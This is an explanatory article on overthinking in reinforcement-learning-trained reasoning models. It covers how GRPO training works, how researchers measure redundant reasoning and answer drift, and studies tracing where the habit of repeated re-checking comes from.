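# Overthinking in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

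## How reasoning models are trained and what overthinking looks like

In research on language models, overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. It occurs in reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Given a school arithmetic problem, such a model may solve it in three lines, then question the result, solve it again by another method, try the method on a smaller case, and only then reply. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, credit the name to a 2024 paper by Xingyu Chen and colleagues, who showed that these models use too much computation on simple problems. The pattern has persisted. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that the average share of redundant reasoning ranged from 41% to 74% across the six models tested.

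Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and companies that sell access to a model charge by the token. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, then a marker that closes it, then the final answer. Traces can be very long. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The model wrote about 14,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

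Much of that writing is useful. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026), a Qwen3 model solved 58% of the 2025 AIME problems with its usual traces, but only 25% when forced to answer immediately. The problem is the excess, which researchers measure by reading traces, cutting them short and making the model answer from the partial trace. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow all of this, and mathematics problems have answers that a program can check. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models doing mathematics, and it may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

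### From predicting text to reasoning

A reasoning model begins as an ordinary language model trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then usually add two stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own solutions and is trained to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

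The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces this recipe to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone could produce reasoning, but training was slow and the output was poorly structured and mixed languages. Adding a round of fine-tuning beforehand fixed these faults and improved performance. A smaller model can also be trained through distillation, a shortcut in which it learns to imitate the traces of a larger one. Several of the small models in overthinking studies were trained this way, so they copied their reasoning habits from a larger model trained by reinforcement learning.

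### One training step

The reinforcement learning stage repeats a short procedure, called a step, often a hundred times or more. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A step goes as follows.

The model receives a batch of problems and writes several responses to each. Each response, including both the trace and the answer, is called a rollout. Rollouts for the same problem differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different solution. Wei and colleagues used 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, or 512 rollouts per step, each limited to 28,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues used 16 rollouts per problem.

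Next, a program called the verifier compares each final answer with the known correct one. In the simplest case it returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and this number is the outcome reward. Some set-ups also reward the correct format. The verifier is separate from the model. In self-verification, by contrast, the model itself judges, within its trace, whether a step or an answer is right. It can do this in training or in use, but without access to the known correct answer.

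The rewards then become advantages. An advantage expresses how much better or worse a rollout scored than the average of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's own reward. Take four rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four, gives about ±0.87. The signs stay the same.)

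If only one of the four rollouts is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the three failures get about −0.58 each, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all four are correct, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, even if one rollout took 300 tokens and another 9,000, because the calculation doesn't include length. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which Lee and colleagues use for comparison, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The four rollouts in the first example would then get +0.5 and −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and the variant removes that distortion.

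Finally, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens more probable in rollouts with a positive advantage and less probable in rollouts with a negative one. To keep a single update from changing the model too much, it compares each token's new probability with its probability at the time of sampling, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio leaves a set range. In the standard GRPO runs of Wei and colleagues, the range was 0.80 to 1.28, so the program stopped pushing up the probability of a token in a successful rollout once it had risen by 28%. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. The procedure then repeats with new problems and the updated model.

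### Many rollouts, many paths

"Exploration" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. In reinforcement learning, it usually means sampling many rollouts for the same problem. The engineer chooses the number of rollouts, and the model generates each one independently. GRPO needs more than one because it compares each rollout's reward with the group average. After training, the model normally gives a user a single response to each question.

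Exploration can also mean trying several approaches to a problem within a single trace. Nobody sets the number of approaches. The model learns during training when to drop one and start another, and it continues to do this in use, where every rejected approach adds tokens to the output. The number of rollouts sampled per problem doesn't determine how many approaches each one contains. A training run could sample sixteen rollouts per problem from a model that never changes its approach, or two from a model that changes it twenty times.

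*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives its human annotators examples of what counts as a change of path. A trace changes path if it begins by factoring numbers into primes and then turns to the Euclidean algorithm, which finds a greatest common divisor by repeated division. Solving x + y = 10 and xy = 21 by forming a quadratic equation and then factoring it doesn't count as a change, because the factoring is the next stage of the same method.

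Exploration across samples can shrink while exploration within a single trace grows. Several studies in the survey by Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of answers a model gives across repeated samples. Wei and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO and saw words associated with checking and verifying become more frequent in its traces as training went on. These are separate experiments on different models, but together they suggest that a model's rollouts may become more alike while each one contains more rechecking. Overthinking concerns what happens within each trace.

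### An annotated example

Hu and colleagues describe reasoning as a loop in which a model proposes a path, develops it, and checks the result. Overthinking occurs when the model leaves a path too soon or fails to stop. The example trace below is invented and much shorter than a real one. In it, the model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The correct answer is 47.

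| Text of the trace | What happens |
|---|---|
| "I'll count the numbers divisible by neither and subtract from 100. There are 67 not divisible by 3. Of those, 14 are divisible by 5." | The model opens a path, and it is a sound one: 67 − 14 = 53, and 100 − 53 = 47. |
| "Hmm, this is getting complicated. Let me try another way." | It abandons the path two subtractions short of the answer. |
| "Multiples of 3: 33. Multiples of 5: 20. Multiples of both: 6. So 33 + 20 − 6 = 47." | A new path succeeds. This is answer emergence, the first point at which the correct answer can be extracted and checked. |
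| "Wait, let me verify. 100/3 gives 33, 100/5 gives 20, 100/15 gives 6. Yes, 47." | It re-checks by repeating the same calculation. |
| "Let me test the method up to 15: 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. The numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15. That is 7, so 47 holds." | It re-checks again, this time on a smaller case. |
| "But 'or' might mean one or the other and not both. Then I remove the 6 twice: 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. The answer is 41." | It drifts from the right answer to a wrong one. |

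The verifier receives 41 and returns a reward of 0. If the trace had ended at any point between the first 47 and the last paragraph, the reward would have been 1.

### Abandoning a path before any answer

Traces often contain phrases that mark a change of approach. *ReTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for visualising traces, has a label for abandonment and gives "This approach is a dead end" as a typical phrase. Lee and colleagues searched for similar wording, such as "let me try another way", and found it more than four times as often in traces with wrong final answers as in traces with correct ones.

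That ratio is hard to interpret because wrong traces tend to be longer, which leaves more room for abandoned paths. Abandonment per hundred words was rare in both right and wrong traces. Harder problems also produce both more changes of path and more wrong answers. And searching for phrases doesn't show whether an abandoned path was any good. Leaving a dead end is sensible, but a model wastes effort when it leaves a path that would have worked, as in the illustration, or keeps starting new paths without following any of them far enough to find out.

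Many of the usual measurements also miss this form of overthinking. Researchers often find where the answer first appears in a trace and measure how much reasoning follows. This kind of abandonment happens before the answer appears, so a trace can score well even if it spent most of its tokens on approaches that didn't lead to the answer.

### Re-checking after the right answer

Only some re-checking improves the answer. Wei and colleagues show a small model's responses to one problem at three stages of training. The problem asks how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop, and the answer is 204. Early in training, the model correctly worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but gave 344 as its final answer. By the middle of training, it had added a step converting the hours to minutes, which corrected its answer to 204. Late in training, it reached 204, wrote "Wait, let's ensure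 all steps are accurate", repeated the whole solution, and got the same answer.

On an AIME problem about a lottery, a Qwen3 model without the researchers' own training reached the correct answer, 116, and then kept checking it. It reconsidered the meaning of "at least two", recounted the cases, tried small examples and other lotteries, and repeatedly arrived at 116. About 12,200 of the trace's 22,808 characters came after the answer first appeared.

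*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepSeek-R1 trace on an easier problem. The function log x² is defined for x < a or x > b, and the task is to find a + b. The first step establishes that x can be anything except zero, so a and b are both 0 and the answer is 0. The model then takes 85 more steps, in which it derives the same result in a dozen ways, checks whether "log" means the natural logarithm or base 10, and considers whether the problem might have intended a logarithm to base x. A long trace is not necessarily a sign of overthinking, however. The paper also shows a 45-step trace on converting numbers between bases in which every step was necessary, and cutting it anywhere lost the answer.

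Calling any of this waste relies partly on hindsight, because the researcher has an answer key showing that 116 is right and the model doesn't. A single check of an uncertain result is reasonable, and on another problem it might catch a mistake. The later checks are harder to justify because they only repeat earlier ones. *ReTrace* similarly uses one label for steps that question an assumption or fix an error, and another for steps that go back over something the model has already checked.

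### Drifting from a right answer to a wrong one

Caldarella and colleagues distinguish verbose overthinking, in which the extra reasoning leaves a correct answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, in which it leads the model to abandon a correct answer. Harmful overthinking is answer drift, which Lee and colleagues define using the sequence of answers a model commits to along the trace. Drift has occurred if the last answer is wrong and any earlier one was right. In two cases they describe, the model found the correct solution, moved away from it, and kept trying other approaches until it ran out of tokens without giving a final answer.

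The slips can be crude. Caldarella and colleagues mostly studied models that read images as well as text. One of these models correctly found an angle of 65°, then reasoned that twice x is 180° − 157° = 23°, so x is 61°. Another counted six missing bricks in a picture of a wall, then misread the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. When the researchers had another language model sort the cases by type of error, calculation mistakes were never the largest group for any combination of model and test. The most common errors were always misreadings of the picture or faulty logic. The illustration above ends with an error of logic, since its sums are correct but the answer changes because of an unjustified new reading of "or".

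The measured rate of drift depends heavily on how researchers look for it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, asked small open-weight models for an answer every 512 tokens and found that only about 1% to 4% of traces held a correct answer early on and ended with a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues asked after every line of the trace and reported drift on a third of the 2025 AIME problems. The two studies used different models, but part of the gap probably comes from the method. Asking more often gives more chances to catch a correct answer that the model held only briefly, and Zhou and colleagues' count rose from 5 to 7 of 240 traces when they asked twice as often.

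## How much of a reasoning trace the model needed

Researchers who study answer drift interrupt a trace to see whether the model has lost a correct answer. Interrupting a trace can also show how early the model could have answered correctly. A model that answers correctly when stopped a third of the way through didn't need the rest of the trace to get the answer right. Zhai and colleagues used this idea to measure redundancy. They found that, on two sets of mathematics problems, four open-weight models could on average have skipped between 61% and 93% of their steps. The higher figures should be interpreted cautiously because some of these models may not have needed a trace at all.

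### The truncation test

The test starts with a trace that led to a correct final answer. A program divides it into N steps. In Zhai and colleagues' version, a new step begins at each blank line and before any sentence that opens with a word such as "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively". Pieces shorter than 12 words join the step before them.

The researchers keep the first k steps and delete the rest. They add the marker that closes the trace, followed by the words "The final answer is", and let the model complete the sentence. It gets at most 64 tokens, too few to start reasoning again at any length. They do this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compare each forced answer with the answer key. (For traces of more than 30 steps, they try about 30 evenly spaced cuts.) The smallest k that produces the correct answer is the critical point, k*, and

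redundancy = 1 − k*/N

Without its last paragraph, the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 has five steps and ends on the correct answer, 47, which first appears in step 3. If the model answers wrongly after steps 1 and 2 and correctly after step 3, then k* = 3 and redundancy is 1 − 3/5 = 40%. But step 1 already contains the numbers 67 and 14, leaving only two subtractions to do. A model that can do them while completing the final sentence will answer 47 after step 1, and redundancy is then 1 − 1/5 = 80%. With its last paragraph restored, the trace ends on 41, which is wrong, so the test excludes it.

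The test finds when the model can produce the answer, which may be well before the model writes it down. One DeepSeek-R1 trace, on a problem about seating people in a circle, ran to 141 steps. The first step only set up the calculation, but the model answered correctly when forced to answer right after it, which gives a redundancy of 1 − 1/141, or 99.3%. Either the model did the calculation without writing it out or the answer was already familiar.

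### Results on school and competition problems

Zhai and colleagues used 60 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, which are graded from Level 1 to Level 5. Each model attempted each problem three times, with a stated limit of 8,192 tokens. This produced 2,520 traces, of which 1,880 were correct. As a check, the researchers also gave the shortened traces to an outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which isn't a reasoning model.

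| Model | Problems | Average steps per trace | Median steps needed | Redundancy, model's own answer | Redundancy, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
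| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

On MATH-500, redundancy fell as the problems got harder. Between Level 1 and Level 5 it dropped from 72% to 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73% to 46% for R1-Distill-7B, a small model distilled from it. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, was still at 85% on the hardest problems. The number of steps needed rose much more sharply, from an average of 1.0 at Level 1 to 30.5 at Level 5 for Qwen3, so a good part of the extra length on hard problems was useful.

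These percentages are less exact than they look. Changing the 12-word threshold for merging steps hardly affected DeepSeek-R1's result on MATH-500, but all four versions gave about 76%, while the main result for the same model and problems is 69%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that the outside judge's figures were lower because Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may instead have been able to solve many of the problems unaided. The judge also saw the problems, so even its figures may include some answers that owed little to the trace. In a related test on MATH-500, the judge needed at least the first half of a trace to answer 75% to 85% of the problems correctly.

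### The earlier measure

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of overthinking, counted the solutions models wrote instead of forcing answers. When several models were asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as the conventional ones. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, which included stating the sum, counting objects, checking by subtraction, and converting the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. The first solution took 39 tokens and was already correct.

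Chen and colleagues proposed two measures. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens written up to the end of the first correct solution. In this example, it is 39 of 901 tokens, or 4.3%. A response with no correct solution scores zero, and the final figure is the average over all problems. Process efficiency is the share of tokens in solutions that use a new method. The 13 solutions used seven different methods, and the solutions that introduced them took up 323 tokens, or 35.8%.

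Across three sets of math problems, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview had outcome efficiencies between 42% and 52%. When a response contained a correct solution, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. The models also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones.

Both studies include DeepSeek-R1, so their results can be roughly compared. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues' figures imply that about half of its tokens came after the first correct solution. Zhai and colleagues put its redundancy at 78%. Much of the gap probably consists of steps that the model wrote before reaching the answer but did not need. Those steps look like ordinary working to a reader, and removing them would require the model to do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

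Outcome efficiency counts failures as zero, so it can make hard problems look more wasteful than they are. QwQ-32B-Preview had an outcome efficiency of only 38% on the 2024 AIME problems, but it solved just 47% of them. Dividing 38 by 47 suggests that, when the model succeeded, about four fifths of its tokens came before the first correct solution. The same calculation gives 43% on ASDIV, a set of elementary-school problems.

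### Answering without a trace

In six of the eight rows of the table above, the model needed only the first step of the median trace. Zhai and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to force an answer with no trace. Their k starts at 1, so a problem that the model could have answered immediately looks the same as one that it solved in the first step.

This also affects the percentages, because when k* = 1, redundancy equals 1 − 1/N and depends only on how many steps the model wrote. A model that needed no reasoning would score 80% if it wrote five steps and 98% if it wrote fifty. R1-Distill-7B averaged 5.5 steps on GSM8K, so it could hardly have scored much above 80% there. Its lower figure doesn't show that it used its reasoning better than QwQ-32B.

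Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, included the missing control, an answer forced before any reasoning. They also forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning, using four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On multiple-choice questions, the initial answer stayed the same throughout in 50% to 68% of cases. On mathematics problems with short numerical answers, it did so in only 8% to 31% of cases.

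Accuracy followed the same pattern. When the researchers stopped the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, before it began reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and 60 on mathematics. It therefore solved at most about 40% of the mathematics problems without a reasoning trace.

Other results put the boundary between problems that need reasoning and those that don't in a similar place. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off scored between 89% and 97% on questions chosen to expose overthinking. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models from 2026 on 80 much harder competition problems, and both needed reasoning to do well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 70.0% with reasoning and 30.5% without it, while GLM-5.2 solved 89.9% with reasoning and 21.4% without it.

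The very high redundancy on GSM8K may therefore come largely from problems that the models could have answered without reasoning. A better rule for when to stop would leave some of this waste, whereas switching off reasoning for easy questions would remove all of it. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, where the models needed 16 to 32 steps on average, the unneeded steps are more likely to come from a failure to stop.

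### The first correct answer may not last

Zhai and colleagues define k* by the first correct forced answer, even if the model would have answered wrongly a few steps later. But forced answers are unstable. In Datta and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B changed its forced answer nearly seven times per mathematics problem on average, and more than half of those changes reversed within a few sentences. The truncation test, with up to 30 cuts per trace, can pick up such short-lived answers, just as frequent checks for drift do.

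Datta and colleagues instead counted the tokens after the last change of answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, the answer never changed in 31% of traces. In the rest, about half of the tokens came after the last change. If the traces with unchanged answers count as wholly redundant, the overall redundant share is roughly 66%, compared with the 91% Zhai and colleagues report for a closely related model on MATH-500. The difference in definition may not explain the whole gap, because the samples differ and Datta and colleagues also included traces that ended in wrong answers. But a figure near two thirds is probably a better estimate of how much of its trace this model writes after its answer has settled.

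Deleting steps one at a time gives an even more extreme result. Zhai and colleagues removed single steps from MATH-500 traces 8,507 times, and the answer changed only 80 times. This is weak evidence of how much reasoning the model needed, because a trace that repeats its answer several times can lose almost any one step, including the one that first produced the answer, without changing the final answer.

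### Failed traces and the benefit of hindsight

The truncation test excludes every trace that ended in a wrong answer, a quarter of the traces in this study. Those traces can be very long, and their length may have a different cause. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a failed attempt by DeepSeek V4 Pro that ran to 94,254 tokens, about five times as long as a successful attempt on a different problem. Most of the extra tokens went into working along a path, and relatively few into checking or exploring. This is only one pair of traces, but it shows that a long failed attempt need not consist of repeated checks.

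A token limit makes the selection stronger, because a model that runs out of tokens gives no answer and its trace drops out of the sample. It is unclear how strictly the 8,192-token limit applied here, because the longest tenth of Qwen3's MATH-500 responses averaged 8,898 words, which would exceed it.

A more basic problem is that k* can be found only in hindsight, using an answer key. Zhai and colleagues tried a stopping rule that doesn't need one, ending DeepSeek-R1's trace as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This removed 68% of the words, close to the measured redundancy, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The model often restated an intermediate result before doing the last calculation, which triggered the rule too early.

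Accuracy falls less when traces are cut at better-chosen points. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting traces where the model was unsure which token to write next removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6%. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from Qwen3-4B's internal activity whether its answer would still change. On mathematics, using the classifier to decide when to stop saved 41% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, while stopping at random saved 47% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 22 points.

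A model's internal activity therefore contains some of the information that the answer key gives the researcher. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to general-knowledge questions from its internal activity while it reasoned. In 215 of 522 traces, the classifier was at least 90% confident from start to finish. The model reconsidered something, went back on it or announced a sudden realisation in about 2% of the steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. These steps were more common when the answer was still uncertain, so some that changed nothing were probably reasonable at the time.

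### Other subjects and newer models

Outside mathematics, the amount of unneeded reasoning depends on whether a question requires recall or working something out. Boppana and colleagues compared MMLU-Redux, a broad knowledge test, with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B could often give their final answer almost from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, their forced answers were near chance at first and improved gradually. Stopping once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

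Choosing a tool may need even less reasoning. Datta and colleagues gave models a request and had them pick one software tool from a list. In 87% to 99% of cases, the choice made before any reasoning never changed. For search queries, which counted as unchanged if their meaning stayed close, the range was 54% to 88%. An answer that stops changing can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, about half of the tokens came after the last change of answer, but accuracy was only 5%.

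Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, measured how much of a correct trace came after the right answer first appeared in the text. For Qwen3-32B, the share ranged from 32% on the 2025 AIME to 69% on another set of problems, and was about half on GPQA-Diamond. This method can err on mathematics problems, where a program looks only for the correct number, which may appear by chance. But it doesn't count an answer before the model has written it.

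Luo and Chen also tested whether models could do without some of this text. While the large model reasoned, a much smaller one lowered the probability of words likely to open another check. The method cut text without using the answer key. Qwen3-32B wrote 46% less on GPQA-Diamond, and its accuracy fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance. On programming problems it wrote only 16% less, with almost the same accuracy. Granite-4.2-30B, an IBM model released in 2026, wrote 40% less on two sets of competition problems and lost no accuracy.

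That result shows that a model from 2026 can still write much more than it needs. The strongest closed models may differ. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was shorter and branched less than that of three other closed models. But a short trace can still contain unneeded steps, and OpenAI doesn't publish the full traces needed for a direct truncation test.

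## Where the habit of doubting and restarting comes from

Many of the unneeded steps in a trace begin with the same few words. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) identifies "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that a model is reconsidering what it has written. Reinforcement learning might create this habit or strengthen one the model learned in pretraining. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, although the best-known example initially seemed to support the first.

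### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 alongside DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, with GRPO for 10,400 steps. They prompted the model to reason before answering, but didn't mention checking or backtracking. The reward depended only on a correct answer and the right format.

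The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered its work. The developers called this an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that a model can develop advanced strategies by itself if it has the right incentives.

The published example of an "aha moment" is less impressive than the name suggests. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The excerpt ends there, so it doesn't show whether starting over helped.

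Some of the growth in length also came from a higher token limit. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the limit on each rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning had created the habit, models should rarely show it before that training. Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab tested this in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (February 2025), using several base models, which are trained only to predict text. They gave each model 500 mathematics problems, sampled 40,000 responses from it at ten levels of randomness, and searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again".

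Base models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families all produced such phrases, and the Qwen2.5 models did so most often. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced none. The researchers didn't count "wait" because it doesn't reliably indicate that a model is reflecting, so their figures don't show how often base models write the word that defined DeepSeek's aha moment.

Much of this reflection did not help, and Liu and colleagues call the unhelpful cases superficial self-reflection. A base model sometimes corrected an error or confirmed a right answer, but in other cases it changed a correct answer to a wrong one (x = 12 to x = 4, for example) or kept re-checking without reaching a valid answer. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smallest model Liu and colleagues examined, most of the reflective phrases appeared in responses with wrong answers. Problem difficulty may explain part of that pattern,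 as with the abandoned paths that Lee and colleagues counted.

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI looked for the same ability even earlier, while a model was still learning to predict text. They tested 40 checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of the open OLMo-2 models on six sets of problems. They gave each checkpoint a faulty line of reasoning, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. The checkpoint recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set when the researchers had planted the error, and in 154 when the error was the model's own.

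The experiment set a low bar of one recovery among hundreds of problems, and the researchers usually supplied the "Wait," themselves, so it shows an ability to respond to doubt more than a habit of expressing it. A second test used the models' own errors on school arithmetic problems. How often checkpoints said their earlier work was wrong correlated strongly with the logarithm of training compute (0.75), but how often they reached the right answer correlated only weakly (0.26). This test was hard by design, because it kept only problems that every checkpoint of the same size had failed.

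These results suggest that reinforcement learning may only have to make the word "wait" more likely, without teaching the model what to write after it. DeepSeek's description of its training data is consistent with this. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, says that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained only on web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The developers conclude that the base model had seen a significant amount of reasoning. R1-Zero's base model had therefore probably been trained on many worked solutions, even though R1-Zero was not fine-tuned on any.

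### How training selects one habit from several

The makers of most open-weight models don't publish their training data, so it is hard to trace a habit to its source. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training their own small models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The data included three collections of worked solutions in recognisable formats, two in different styles of computer code and one in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward and tracked which format the models used.

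In the main example, the model switched almost entirely to one format during its first pass through the training problems. This was usually the format with the most accurate answers, even if it was not the most common at the start. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the first code style and 28% in the second, and ended up using the second. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in the original training data, the model settled on that style instead, even though the second was still more accurate at the start. The model's final accuracy was also lower.

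Zhao and colleagues studied formats, so their experiment isn't direct evidence about doubt. But it shows that rewarding correct answers can make one of a model's existing habits its default, even when a better one is available. If a model's successful rollouts tend to include a re-check, the same process could make re-checking routine even on problems that don't need it.

Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game where players combine three or four numbers to reach a target. They gave a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned to finish within the token limit and format its answer correctly, and its responses became shorter. After that, it began to earn the larger reward by making more attempts per response. Retrying is a sensible way to play Countdown, but superficial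 self-reflection also increased, which made the responses longer.

In a second run, the same group trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems. Its responses first shortened and then lengthened, but the number of reflective phrases did not follow the same pattern. This is evidence against treating length as a measure of doubt, so the growth in R1-Zero's responses doesn't by itself show how much more often it doubted its work.

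### Inheritance through imitation

Distilled models acquire the habit more directly, by copying their teacher. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's reasoning to train other models, and then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. This kind of training makes every token in the example more likely, including each "wait", whether it led the teacher to catch an error or only to confirm the same answer yet again. The smaller model also makes different mistakes from its teacher, so it may learn to express doubt where only the teacher had reason to.

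*First Try Matters* (2025) tested how strongly this inheritance depends on the examples. It used six sets of training traces with the same total number of tokens. Each trace in the first set contained exactly one reflection, each trace in the second contained exactly two, and so on up to six. The researchers cut longer traces at the chosen reflection and had the text continue from there, so that no example broke off abruptly.

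Models trained on the traces with six reflections were more accurate than models trained on the traces with one, and wrote on average 5,636 more tokens of reflection per rollout. A developer who chooses training examples by the accuracy of the resulting model therefore has a reason to keep examples with more reflections, which also make the model write more.

Later reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove habits a model has copied from another. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro et al., 2025) grouped similar sentences from several models, and one group contained remarks about an approach becoming too messy. The paper's examples of these remarks came from both a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which is the same distilled model after further reinforcement learning.

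### Do the restarts reflect real changes of approach?

Most of these studies count words such as "wait", which a model can write without changing its approach. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* applied a stricter test to more than a million traces. The study trained three models with GRPO: Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 1,000 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B for 500. It saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and sampled eight responses per problem from each, at four levels of randomness. The smallest model attempted cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. The larger two attempted only MATH-500.

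A trace counted as containing a change of approach only if it included a phrase signalling reconsideration and GPT-4o judged that the model had then actually revised its plan, for example by rejecting an earlier idea or switching methods. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test cases. The annotators agreed with one another in only about 70% of comparisons, so the category is somewhat ambiguous.

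| Model | Task | Traces with a change of approach | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| All traces | | 6.3% | 6.6% | 29.0% |

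Changes of approach did not become more frequent as training went on, and later checkpoints did not make better use of them. True aha moments were extremely rare. A case counted as one if the model had consistently failed a problem at earlier checkpoints, had rarely changed approach on it, and then did better in traces where it changed approach.

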